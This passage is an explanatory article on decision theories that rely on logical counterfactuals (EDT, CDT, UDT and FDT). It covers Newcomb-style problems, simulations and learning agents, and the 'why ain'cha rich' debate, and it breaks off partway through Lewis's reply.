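# How to evaluate decision theories that rely on logical counterfactuals

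## What are updateless decision theory and logical counterfactuals?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choice will lead to. Most decision theorists agree that the agent should maximize expected utility. To do this, it multiplies the value of each possible outcome of an act by that outcome's probability, adds up the products, and chooses the act with the largest sum. Decision theorists disagree about which probabilities to use. "The probability that I end up rich if I do this" can be interpreted in more than one way. The interpretations agree in most everyday situations, but they give different probabilities when someone has predicted the agent's choice and acted on the prediction, or when a second agent reasons exactly as the first one does.

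Updateless decision theory (UDT) and functional decision theory (FDT) are closely related. An agent that follows either one asks what would happen if its own decision procedure produced a different output. If the procedure is a fixed program, its output is a mathematical fact, like the answer to a sum, so a different output is impossible. A claim about what would happen in such an impossible case is a logical counterfactual, which philosophers also call a "counterpossible". Nobody can run an experiment in which a fixed program returns a different output, so the people who argue over UDT and FDT have to judge them by how well agents that follow them do, by counterexamples, by intuitions and by proofs.

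### Newcomb's problem and two readings of "if"

The dispute goes back to Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) give in *Functional Decision Theory*, an agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only B ("one-boxing"). A predictor whose past predictions were right 99% of the time has already predicted the choice and left. She put the million in B if she expected one-boxing and nothing in it otherwise.

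Nozick framed the problem as a collision between two principles, according to *Preface to this edition* (2016), a historical note from Cambridge University Press. One was the expected utility theory of Richard Jeffrey, which weights each payoff by the agent's degree of belief that she will get it, conditional on her performing the act. Decision theorists now call this approach evidential decision theory (EDT). With a 99% predictor the sums are:

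- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So an EDT agent takes one box. In general, write V for the value of the outcome, x for what the agent has observed and E for expectation. She chooses the act a that maximises

E(V | Obs = x, Act = a).

The vertical bar stands for ordinary conditional probability, and "if I do a" here means "supposing I learn that I do a". The best act is the one that would be the best news. (The formula needs each act to have some probability above zero, because a probability conditional on an event of probability zero is undefined.)

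Nozick's other principle, dominance, is to prefer one act to another if it turns out better whatever the state of the rest of the world. Let p be the agent's probability that B is full. The predictor has already acted, so nothing the agent does now can alter p. One-boxing is then worth p × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which is $1,000 more whatever p is. Followers of causal decision theory (CDT) reason this way and take both boxes.

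Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, a paper that first appeared in 1978, gave CDT one of its classic statements. They start from the thought that a person weighing a decision asks, of each act, what would happen if she performed it. The probability that matters to them is therefore the probability of a counterfactual. Dorst, in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, sets out their formula:

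U(A) = Σ prob(A □→ S) × D(S)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes S, the boxed arrow reads "if I were to do A, then S would obtain", and D(S) is how much the agent desires S. Later authors often write the same idea with the "do" operator of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The agent draws a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. She sets the node for her act by hand, cuts it off from its own causes, and recomputes only what lies downstream. In that notation a CDT agent maximises

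E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x).

In Newcomb's problem the contents of box B do not lie downstream of the act, so they stay as they are in both calculations.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference between the two readings with an agent who may pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. Learning that she picked up the $1 would suggest that she had a good reason, such as a stranger nearby buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if she had taken the $1 with everything else as it actually is, she would be poorer than if she had taken the $100. EDT relies on the first reading of "if" and CDT on the second.

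The smoking lesion problem also separates the theories, but without a predictor. In an imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion in the arteries makes people love smoking and gives them lung cancer 99% of the time. People without the lesion get cancer 1% of the time. An agent who cannot tell whether she has the lesion values smoking at $1,000 and escaping cancer at $1,000,000. A CDT agent smokes because smoking does not change her chance of cancer. On the standard analysis, an EDT agent abstains because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. Some evidential theorists dispute this. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued in his "tickle defence" that an EDT agent would smoke, though the same argument implies that she would also two-box in Newcomb's problem.

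### Choosing a policy by the prior

Followers of CDT and EDT update their beliefs on what they have observed before they compare acts. Followers of UDT skip this update.

The standard illustration is counterfactual mugging. Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, imagines Omega, a perfectly honest being that can predict what people will do. Omega tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid on tails. Omega now appears, explains these rules, tells her the coin came up tails, and asks for the $100.

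Before the toss, being the kind of agent who pays is worth

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950,

and being the kind who refuses is worth nothing. Yet the agent whom Omega asks knows that the coin fell tails. If she pays she is $100 down, and if she refuses she keeps her money. Nesov closes the obvious exits: she had no warning and so could not sign a contract beforehand, she will never meet Omega again, and she may not console herself that some parallel world holds a richer copy of her. CDT and EDT agents refuse. Had Omega offered them the deal early enough, either would have agreed to it, as LessWrong's reference entry, *Updateless Decision Theory* (2025), points out. (The entry assumes an agent who gives no credence to being a simulated copy inside Omega's forecast. One who takes that possibility seriously may pay under CDT or EDT too.)

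A UDT agent pays. To state her rule takes two terms. A policy is a rule that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make, and the prior is the set of probabilities she held before the observations of the case at hand. She ranks whole policies by their expected utility under the prior, and then carries out the best one whatever she sees. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the value of a policy f as

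EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E).

The sum runs over the possible histories E of the world. M(f, E) is the probability that E would come about if the agent implemented f, and U(E) is the utility of that history. The agent finds the policy f* with the highest total and, on observing X, does f*(X). The formula for EU does not condition on X, so in counterfactual mugging the heads branch keeps its weight of one half even after the agent has seen tails. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (cousin_it, 2010) describes an agent who surveys a heads universe and a tails universe, with weights that never change, and asks what her decision implies in each.

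An updateless agent still uses her evidence, because a policy can prescribe different acts for different observations. Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, shows this with an urn of five red and five white balls. Before each draw, an agent must state the probability that the next ball is red, and she earns more for better forecasts. The policy with the best average score over all possible orders of drawing is to announce the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, which is also what an agent who updated by Bayes's rule would announce. Most of the time, the best policy prescribes the same acts as ordinary updating. The exceptions arise when what the agent would do after one observation affects how she fares after another.

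Dai's first version ranked single outputs for the input actually received, but he soon changed it to rank whole policies. The LessWrong entry explains why with a coordination puzzle. Someone shows the agent the result of a coin flip and lets her choose $10 or $20, but gives her nothing if her answer differs from the one she would have given had the coin landed the other way. An agent who optimises one answer at a time will choose $10 if her prior leads her to expect that she would answer "$10" in the other case. An agent who compares policies will choose $20, because answering "$20" either way pays more than any other policy.

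Two other cases depend on the same step. In Parfit's hitchhiker, an agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take her to the city if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce payment there but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Once in the city, a UDT agent pays, but CDT and EDT agents see nothing to gain by paying, so a driver who foresees this leaves them in the desert.

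In the transparent Newcomb problem, the agent can see into both boxes. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in box B if and only if she forecast that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the $1,000 behind. If both boxes are full, CDT and EDT agents take both, because they can already see the million and their choice neither causes nor indicates anything about it. A UDT agent instead chooses the policy with the highest expected value under its prior. If the predictor is 99% accurate, leaving the $1,000 when B is full and taking it when B is empty is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010, while always taking both is worth $11,000, so the UDT agent leaves the $1,000.

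The exact wording of the predictor's rule matters. If she simply tried to forecast the agent's act, an agent who resolved to take one box only when the million was missing would falsify every forecast. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) avoids this problem by having the predictor forecast how the agent would respond to one particular observation.

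### Changing the output of a fixed program

Counterfactual mugging and the hitchhiker concern how an agent should treat her evidence. The twin prisoner's dilemma involves no evidence and illustrates the second idea behind UDT.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) uses a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which two identical deterministic programs play once without communicating, and each knows that the other is identical. Each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

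A CDT agent assigns some probability p to the other program's cooperating and holds it fixed, since her move has no causal influence on the other machine. Cooperation is worth 2p to her and defection 2p + 1, so she defects, and so does her twin. A UDT agent reasons that one algorithm determines both moves. If this algorithm outputs "cooperate", both players cooperate and she gets 2; if it outputs "defect", she gets 1. She cooperates, and purely for her own gain. (An EDT agent cooperates as well, on the ground that her own cooperation is good evidence of her twin's.)

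Now suppose the program outputs "cooperate". To reach that output, it had to evaluate what would happen if it output "defect". But a deterministic program with a fixed input has exactly one output. If that output is "cooperate", there is no possible world in which the program returns "defect" on that input, just as there is none in which 6288 and 1048 don't add up to 7336. The supposition resembles "if I had left the house earlier" only in grammar, because I could have left earlier without breaking any law of logic.

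To use such a supposition, an agent needs to know what else would differ if its output did. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence and explain it with pocket calculators. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe will show the same answer to the same sum, although neither acts on the other, because both displays depend on the same arithmetical function. A scribe in Paris who copies down a calculator's answer also depends on it, in the familiar causal way. The calculators' colors don't depend on each other, even if the one in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink. Had the scribe bought a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. A good predictor is like the second calculator, because she works out what the agent's decision procedure will output. The lesion is like the pink casing, since it would not change if the agent's output did.

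FDT builds on this relation. The agent treats her choice as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would be best. Her graph G contains logical relations as well as causal ones, and the node that she sets by hand represents the output of her decision function on her inputs, where a CDT agent would set the movement of her body. With P for her probabilities, she maximises

E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)).

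In Newcomb's problem, setting the node for the output of the FDT agent's decision function to "one-box" changes both her act and the predictor's forecast of it, so box B is full with probability 0.99 and her expected payoff is $990,000. Setting the node to "two-box" gives $11,000. These payoffs match EDT's. In the smoking lesion problem, the payoffs differ from EDT's because cancer does not depend on the output of anyone's decision function, so the FDT agent smokes.

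Yudkowsky and Soares find that the agent cannot avoid the impossible supposition by asking "What if I ran a different decision procedure?" instead, even though another program could have been in her place. The predictor in Newcomb's problem modelled the procedure that the agent actually runs. To keep the prediction consistent with her action, she must imagine that the predictor made its prediction as though that procedure had behaved like the substitute, which again means supposing that a fixed function gave an output it does not give. So FDT needs logical counterfactuals, which have no agreed definition. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) calls the notion "not yet mathematically well-defined".

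### How UDT and FDT are related

Soares and Fallenstein present UDT as the union of the two ideas above, choosing policies by the prior and using logical counterfactuals. FDT as Yudkowsky and Soares write it down selects an act for the observation at hand, but they add that their preferred version selects policies, and on that version the two theories nearly coincide. MacDermott and colleagues define FDT outright as CDT with two changes: the agent chooses a decision rule without conditioning on her observations, and she reads causation logically. They then try each change separately:

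| Theory | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | two boxes | two boxes | defect |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| EDT | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
| FDT with updating | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

The second row shows an agent who chooses policies by their ordinary causal effects, without logical counterfactuals. She one-boxes because, in MacDermott and colleagues' model, her policy causally affects the predictor's forecast. She still defects against her twin, since physically changing her own policy would not change the twin's. An agent who uses logical counterfactuals without the updateless step cooperates with her twin but takes both boxes when she can see the million.

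Dai's view still differs from FDT. The LessWrong entry quotes a remark by Soares that Dai does not accept FDT's surgery on graphs and hopes instead to condition, as EDT does, on a probability distribution that is uncertain about logical facts. This leaves some doubt about what UDT implies in the smoking lesion problem. AlephNeil (2010), in *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, argues that a UDT agent smokes, because she chooses her own program afresh and so discards any supposed link between the lesion and her decision. MacDermott and colleagues also read Dai's intended notion of dependence as logical and causal, but grant that two theories without formal definitions are hard to compare. Many writers use "FDT" for the whole family of theories.

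These theories developed largely outside academic journals. According to *Timeline of decision theory*, Nesov posted counterfactual mugging on the discussion site LessWrong on 19 March 2009, and Dai's post followed on 13 August. Dai had not yet settled on the name UDT. He said he wrote the post because Yudkowsky seemed unlikely to publish his own "timeless decision theory" any time soon, and he framed the problem as that of an AI that can read its own source code and must decide what that code should return. Yudkowsky published his account in 2010, and his paper with Soares introducing FDT followed in 2017.

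Even the older theories are not yet final. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, redefines EDT and CDT with structural equations, a tool from statistics, and proposes a further theory. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) defends CDT's answer to the standard Newcomb problem. It also presents a series of cases, from the smoking lesion to Newcomb's boxes, as a challenge to anyone who would smoke in the first case and take one box in the last to say where the right answer changes.

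## Can experiments or simulations decide between decision theories?

Experiments and simulations have shown how various agents fare under various conditions, but they have not ended the dispute between decision theories, because its parties disagree about things that payoffs do not reveal. A direct test would be to build a reliable predictor, invite volunteers to take one box or two, and see who leaves with more money. Researchers have gone some way towards this by designing a laboratory predictor, simulating populations of competing agents, and writing programs that learn from their own payoffs.

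### What a trial leaves open

Decision theories are claims about what an agent ought to do. If nine volunteers in ten took both boxes, that would be a fact about volunteers, and a follower of EDT could reply that nine in ten had chosen badly. (Surveys of what people choose may still be evidence about their intuitions.)

Each trial shows the payoff only for the choice that was made. Suppose a volunteer in Newcomb's problem takes only box B and finds $1,000,000 in it. A follower of CDT holds that she would have had $1,001,000 if she had taken both boxes, since the other box held $1,000. A follower of FDT holds that she would most likely have had only $1,000, because the predictor would have foreseen her choice and left box B empty. They agree about what the boxes contained, how the predictor works and how much the volunteer took home, so the trial doesn't refute either of them.

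Medical researchers have a similar difficulty, since no patient both takes a drug and goes without it. They deal with it by comparing many similar patients. To compare decision theories this way, an experimenter needs cases in which the theories prescribe different acts. Horwich (1985) argued in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem* that familiar decisions don't provide such cases, because CDT and EDT prescribe the same acts in normal circumstances. He still rejected CDT, for reasons that don't rest on observation. He objected to its complexity, its commitment to situations in which every possible act would be irrational, its arbitrary bias about time, and the gap it creates between what one ought to do and what one ought to hope for.

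FDT is just as hard to tell from CDT in everyday life. An FDT agent chooses as a CDT agent would if only her own act depends on the output of her decision function. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, thinks that other things often depend on it too, because people can partly read each other's intentions, as poker players do. But people who can read each other usually also remember and gossip, which gives a CDT agent causal reasons to keep her word.

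Experiments on UDT and FDT face a difficulty that drug trials don't, because these theories' logical counterfactuals describe cases that cannot occur. Running the agent's program again on the same problem gives the same output. An experimenter can get a different output by editing the program or changing the input, but would then be observing a different function, or the same function on a different problem.

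The agent might supply the variation herself by sometimes acting at random. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, discusses this strategy as "epsilon-exploration". The agent takes each available act with at least some small probability. She must be unable to foresee when she will explore, or she could treat exploration as a special case and learn nothing from it about her normal behavior. One way to ensure this is a rule that makes her do something else whenever she becomes too sure of what she will do.

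Even then, she learns only what happens when she acts unpredictably. Suppose she applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read her source code. A rare random theft might go unpunished, because the interviewer could not predict it or regards it as an anomaly. But if she had a settled policy of stealing, the interviewer would not hire her. A program that steals at random once in a thousand nights differs from one that steals whenever it can, so the first program's gains are poor evidence of what the second would gain.

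### The same payoffs sorted two ways

Suppose that an experimenter could run Newcomb's problem on a large scale. A thousand people who take one box and a thousand who take both face a predictor who is right about 99% of each group. The results would be:

| | Box B full | Box B empty | Mean payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 one-boxers | 990 people get $1,000,000 | 10 people get $0 | $990,000 |
| 1,000 two-boxers | 10 people get $1,001,000 | 990 people get $1,000 | $11,000 |

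The one-boxers average $979,000 more than the two-boxers. A follower of EDT needs no other information to choose, since the two averages estimate the expected payoff conditional on each act.

A follower of CDT sorts the same people by what was in the box. Among the 1,000 who had a full box, the ten who took both boxes each got $1,000 more than the 990 who took one. Among the 1,000 who had an empty box, the two-boxers again got $1,000 more. On this view, a fair comparison must hold the contents constant because they were there before anyone chose. The one-boxers did better overall only because 99% of them had a full box, compared with 1% of the two-boxers.

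Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox, and the figures alone aren't enough to determine whether to split the data. In a trial of a blood-pressure drug, it makes sense to compare patients of the same age, because the drug doesn't change anyone's age. Comparing only patients who had the same blood pressure after taking the drug would remove the effect under study. A follower of CDT treats the contents of box B like age, while a follower of FDT treats them more like blood pressure, since they depend on the output of the chooser's decision function. Both accept every number in the table, so adding volunteers would make the numbers more precise but wouldn't settle the disagreement.

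Random assignment, the usual remedy in medicine, doesn't help either, because the result depends on when the experimenter assigns. If he tosses a coin for each volunteer after the predictor has filled the boxes, and the predictor can't foresee the toss, both groups get full boxes equally often and the two-boxers finish $1,000 ahead on average. If he instead gives each volunteer a firm rule before the predictor examines her, and the predictor can detect the rule with 99% accuracy, the one-boxers finish $979,000 ahead on average. Both designs are sound, but the first measures only the effect of the choice, while the second includes the rule's effect on the prediction.

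### Greene's experimental approach

The philosopher Preston Greene builds a general method on this difference in *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018). He compares the decision theorist to an engineer who invents decision theories and a scientist who tests how well they work. Theorists usually justify a decision theory by deriving it from axioms. Greene would first find out which theory produces the most value and only then infer its foundations.

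Greene takes the idea from the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked people to name heads or tails and promised a prize if a partner in another room named the same one. A large majority say "heads" and win much more than half the time. Greene writes that on the standard analysis players should pick at random, which wins only half the time. Schelling concluded that if a rule is the best anyone can find for such a game, that is enough to make it rational, however people justify it.

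Greene's experiments are thought experiments. The theorist varies one thing (the independent variable), controls for whatever might confound the result, and deduces the average payoff from the description of the problem. In Newcomb's problem the answer depends on what she varies and what she holds fixed:

| What varies | What stays fixed | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act | Everything the act does not cause | two boxes | two boxes |
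| The act | Everything the act is not evidence about | one box | two boxes |
| The decision theory | Everything the theory does not cause | one box | one box |

Greene illustrates the top row with a retelling by the philosopher James Joyce. A psychologist stops you on your way to the bank and offers you $1,000. Last Friday he deposited $1,000,000 in your account if he predicted that you would refuse. Accepting the $1,000 leaves you $1,000 richer whatever he did on Friday, even if he tells you about the deposit before you answer. The middle row is an evidential theorist's experiment, which leaves the prediction uncontrolled and records a correlation. In the bottom row, the experiment begins earlier, when the agent could adopt a decision theory. An accurate predictor will then respond to the theory, so agents whose theory leads them to one-box tend to get the million.

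Both causal experiments favor smoking in the smoking lesion problem. Neither the agent's act nor her decision theory affects whether she has the lesion, so if she abstains, she loses the pleasure of smoking and prevents no cancer. Greene considers this a better reason to smoke than the bare intuition that smoking is the sensible choice.

The main obstacle, according to Greene, is that most decision theorists judge an agent by what she believes, and her beliefs may be false. Nozick asked his readers to imagine having "enormous confidence" in the predictor, but we can't infer from that confidence alone who actually gets rich. Greene's remedy is what he calls an idealized experimental resolution. The theorist describes the agent's beliefs in as much detail as the case needs, including her beliefs about chances and causes, then constructs a situation in which those beliefs are accurate and works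 out the average results there. If the agent is 99% confident in the predictor, the predictor in the resolution is right 99% of the time. Greene points out that theorists already do this tacitly whenever they remark that one-boxers tend to be richer.

Greene adds two conditions. The agent must have unlimited processing power, unless the theorist is deliberately studying agents with limits. The payoffs must also make no essential reference to the theory she uses, which he calls theory-extensionality. If a demon kills everyone who follows CDT, that is not evidence against CDT, just as poisoning every patient who takes a flu treatment would not be evidence against the treatment. Newcomb's problem meets this condition because the predictor pays for predicted one-boxing, whichever theory leads to it. Greene leaves open whether every decision problem has a resolution, but he thinks the theorist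 should use one where it exists.

None of this settles which row to use, as Greene acknowledges. He writes that, from the standpoint of a causal experimenter, the dispute over Newcomb's problem is best understood as a disagreement about the independent variable. He prefers to vary theories because, once agents have the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck, it would be odd if being rational held some of them back. This is a version of the argument from riches, which itself needs defending. A causal theorist can grant every payoff in the bottom row and reply that her question was about acts. Greene accepts that her position is consistent, provided she also accepts that rational agents sometimes end up worse off. His approach does make it easier to see what each side wants from a theory.

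It also reveals faults in theories that share his aim. The philosopher Edward McClennen says agents should stick to resolutions they have made, but an agent who first hears of the prediction when she faces the boxes has made none, so she takes both. Under Christopher Meacham's "cohesive decision theory", she follows the strategy she would have chosen by her initial probabilities, before she had any evidence. Greene argues that she must compare strategies by their causal effects, or she will refuse to smoke in the lesion case. But then her choice in Newcomb's problem depends on her initial probability that the prediction had not yet been made. One-boxing gains her nearly $1,000,000 if it hadn't and loses her $1,000 if it had, so with a near-perfect predictor she one-boxes only if that probability is above about one in a thousand. Greene doubts that an agent without any evidence would have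 a definite probability that the prediction was still to come.

Greene suggests that FDT might escape the problem, because an FDT agent asks about the output of a function and doesn't need to locate herself in time. But his method supports FDT only up to a point. If the predictor made the forecast before the agent was born, no theory the agent adopts can influence it, and Greene classifies the case as a test of whatever produced the agent. An FDT agent still one-boxes, because her act and the forecast depend on the same function. To credit her choice with the million, we would have to suppose that the function had a different output, which is again a logical counterfactual.

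Greene's comparisons avoid logical counterfactuals because they are between agents who run different theories, which is possible. For the same reason, they can't show whether an FDT agent's own "what if" reasoning is correct. *Embedded Agency* similarly points out that someone who tries out different agents in a problem has already divided the world into an agent and an environment with a hole for the agent, "which is most of the work". An agent inside the world can't observe the function that describes how the world depends on her.

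### Simulated predictors and populations

In *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, Slezak (2005) proposes building the predictor from existing laboratory equipment. Electrodes on the scalp can detect a "readiness potential", electrical activity in the brain that begins around 400 milliseconds before a person is conscious of deciding. A computer could use this signal to put the million in box B, or leave the box empty, before the subject consciously makes her choice.

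Slezak thinks Newcomb's problem has no right answer, because the subject is trying to fit a prediction of her own decision into the deliberation that produces it. He writes her situation as two sentences: I choose the opposite of whatever the demon predicts, and the demon predicts whatever I choose. Together they resemble the Liar paradox, in which a sentence denies its own truth. In *Realizing Newcomb's Problem*, Slezak (2013) goes further, claiming that a simulation establishes this analysis, "hopefully ending the debate".

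The contradiction comes from assuming that the subject tries to do the opposite of what the machine predicts. Someone who takes one box expecting the machine to have predicted it is not trying to do this, nor is someone who takes both boxes expecting B to be empty. The electrodes make no difference here. If the machine were 99% accurate on 2,000 people, half of whom took one box, it would produce the same payoff table as above, and the two sides would sort the results as they did before.

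Topper has whole decision theories compete in three computer simulations. In the first, 10,000 agents are paired at random to play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Each player scores 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 10 and the cooperator 1. A third of the agents always defect, as CDT agents would, a third always cooperate, and the rest follow FDT. Before playing, each agent receives a signal of the other's type that is right 90% of the time. The FDT agents work out that they should cooperate when the signal indicates another FDT agent and defect otherwise. In the first generation they average 6.8 per game, compared with 6.1 for the defectors and 3.1 for the cooperators.

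After 100 rounds the program copies 1% of the agents, favouring high earners, and removes 1%, mostly low earners. It also changes the type of one agent in a thousand at random. FDT tends to take over the population, but its advantage depends on how accurate the agents' signals about each other are. At 60% accuracy or below, FDT agents always defect and spread no faster than CDT agents. They begin to win at around 65%.

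The second simulation uses the transparent Newcomb problem, with rewards of 10,000 and 1,000 and a predictor who is right 99% of the time. The expected payoffs are

- FDT: 0.99 × 10,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 9,910
- CDT: 0.01 × 11,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 1,100

FDT spreads so quickly that after 200 generations, a population that began with only CDT agents has the same composition as one that began evenly split.

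Topper hopes that such results will dissolve some of the philosophical questions about rationality. But they follow from the rule that theories reproduce according to what their followers earn on average, which is the comparison in the bottom row of Greene's table. If the program compared only agents who had found the same contents in box B, CDT would spread instead. CDT agents would earn 11,000 to the FDT agents' 10,000 when the box was full, and both would earn 1,000 when it was empty. Topper also leaves out EDT, citing its problems and unpopularity. EDT agents cooperate with their twins too, so the prisoner's dilemma gives little reason to prefer FDT to EDT.

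A deeper limitation is that the simulation can't test whether an FDT agent would identify logical dependences correctly, because Topper writes the dependence into the program by hand, stipulating that two FDT agents who receive the same signal will act alike. Topper calls finding such dependences in raw data the biggest open problem in FDT, and nobody yet has a method for doing it.

In the third simulation, FDT's lead depends on a single modelling decision. Each agent names a number from 0 to 100 and earns more the closer she comes to two-thirds of the average. A third of the population guesses at random, a third follows CDT and a third follows FDT. Topper's CDT agents leave each other out of their calculations because each regards the others' guesses as independent of her own. They guess 23.68, while the FDT agents guess 21.05, which is two-thirds of the resulting average. Yet an agent can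 regard other people's guesses as independent of hers and still estimate them accurately. If the CDT agents did so, both groups would guess 20, the average would be (50 + 20 + 20) / 3 = 30, and FDT would have no lead. Topper concedes that the CDT agents' behaviour in this game is "perhaps rather shallow".

### Learning from past payoffs

An agent might also learn from experience instead of using counterfactuals. *Doing what has worked well in the past* (Oesterheld, 2018) starts from the idea that counterfactuals are untestable, so decision theories may be too. It then considers an agent who, in each Newcomb-like problem, repeats whichever act was followed by high rewards in similar problems. Psychologists call this the law of effect. Oesterheld proves that it leads to EDT and describes the proof as trivial. The average reward that has followed an act is an estimate of E(V | Act = a), which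 is what an EDT agent maximises. A learner whose history matched the table of 2,000 volunteers would compare $990,000 with $11,000 and take one box.

Her choice depends on which past problems she counts as similar. In the standard problem she can't see into box B, so she pools all her trials. In the transparent version she would naturally group the trials in which she saw the million separately. In those trials one-boxing has always brought $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,001,000, so she takes both boxes, as an EDT agent does. A follower of CDT could also object that following the law of effect means mistaking a correlation for an effect, and Oesterheld's proof does not address that objection.

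Other learners end up two-boxing even when they can't see into the box. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, study programs that keep an estimate of the value of each act and come to choose the act with the highest estimate. In their Newcomb's problem the predictor responds to the program's policy, here the probability q with which it one-boxes, and she fills box B with probability q. One-boxing pays 10 if the box is full and 0 if it is empty. Two-boxing pays 15 or 5. For a given policy the expected rewards are

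- One-boxing: 10q
- Two-boxing: 15q + 5(1 − q) = 10q + 5

Two-boxing is better by 5 whatever q is. But the policy as a whole earns

q × 10q + (1 − q) × (10q + 5) = 5 + 5q,

which is highest when the program always one-boxes. A program that keeps exploring discovers the advantage of 5, shifts towards two-boxing, and can settle only on a policy that earns 5 when it could have earned 10. Bell and colleagues prove a general version of this. If such a learner has accurate estimates for every act and settles on a policy at all, the policy must be "ratifiable": each act it selects must be the best one available to an agent who has that policy. A program that stops exploring early may get stuck on one-boxing, because it never learns what the other act would have paid.

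Sometimes the learner can't settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, a thought experiment from Gibbard and Harper, a man must spend tomorrow in Damascus or Aleppo, and he will die if Death is in the same city. In Bell and colleagues' version, Death predicts the man's policy, and the best policy is to choose each city with equal probability. A learner that always favours one act and occasionally explores can never adopt that policy, so if it keeps exploring, it keeps switching which city it favours.

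Bell and colleagues' two-boxing result does not contradict Oesterheld's. Their predictor forecasts the probability of each act but can't foresee which act a random draw will select. If she forecast the act itself with a fixed accuracy, the same program would learn to take one box. The result also depends on the kind of value the learner estimates. Bell and colleagues note that learners that assign values to whole policies usually arrive at the policy with the highest evidential expected utility.

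They give the practical example of a self-driving car that picks a careful or an aggressive style at random each morning. Other drivers don't know which style it has picked, so they treat it the same on both kinds of day, and careful driving may look clearly better. But they cut in front of a car known for always driving carefully and refuse it the right of way, so its journeys take longer and it loses some of the safety it was meant to gain. The daily trials measured the effects of careful acts, not of the careful policy the manufacturer would adopt.

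*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Azam and colleagues, 2026) simulates an agent that allows for uncertainty it can't assign probabilities to. The agent ranks each policy by the lowest expected reward under its remaining hypotheses. When an observation rules out a course of events, the agent still keeps track of the value its policy would have had there, much as a UDT agent still counts the heads branch after seeing tails. In Newcomb's problem, it finds the optimal strategy, one-boxing, and outperforms agents built on classical decision theories. However, "optimal" here means the policy that earns the most in an environment where rewards depend on the policy, and this standard favours agents that rank policies over agents that rank acts.

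## Is the best theory the one whose followers end up richest?

FDT agents usually end up far richer than CDT agents in Newcomb's problem, and many defenders of FDT and UDT count this as a strong reason to prefer their theories. Philosophers call this the "why ain'cha rich?" argument. Defenders of EDT were using it against CDT by 1981, almost thirty years before Dai proposed UDT.

### The argument and Lewis's reply

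Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, sets out a version by the philosophers Arif Ahmed and Huw Price:

1. In Newcomb problems, one-boxing brings higher average returns than two-boxing.
2. Everyone can see that this is so.
3. Therefore one-boxing foreseeably does better.
4. Therefore CDT commits its followers to the option that foreseeably does worse.

Ahmed and Price conclude that it is rational to take one box. A causal theorist can agree that one-boxers are richer on average and still ask how that shows anything about rationality.

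Wells (2019), in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, considers two ways of filling the gap. The first adds the premise that a choice is rational if and only if it has the highest expected return. But an act's expected return is an expectation conditional on that act, so this premise is EDT, which the causal theorist rejects. The second, which Wells thinks works better, treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation. On this version, the best explanation of why one-boxers are richer is that they choose rationally and two-boxers don't.

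The philosopher David Lewis, a two-boxer, gives a different explanation in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). He says he never had a choice about the million. There was no million to be had when he chose, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, make the same reply by comparing only people who walk into equally rich rooms, just as a follower of CDT sorts volunteers by what was in the box. One-boxers tend to walk into richer rooms, but a causal theorist regards that as irrelevant to how well they choose.

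Lewis did not expect this to convince a one-boxer. He asked whether both sides must at least agree that a good predictor could make irrational people rich, whatever rationality turns out to be. To his regret, he found that an evidential theorist can consistently deny it.

His proof imagines a predictor who announces a new policy: he will leave the million just when he foresees the choice that EDT condemns. Since $1,000 is a thousandth of $1,000,000, EDT favors one-boxing when the probability of the million given one-boxing exceeds its probability given two-boxing by more than 0.001. There are three possibilities:

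- EDT condemns one-boxing. The predictor then rewards one-boxers, so the million is almost certain given one-boxing and almost certainly absent given two-boxing. But in that case EDT favors one-boxing.
- EDT condemns two-boxing. The predictor then rewards two-boxers, and EDT favors two-boxing.
- EDT is indifferent. The predictor then never leaves the million, so two-boxing is better by $1,000 and EDT is not indifferent.

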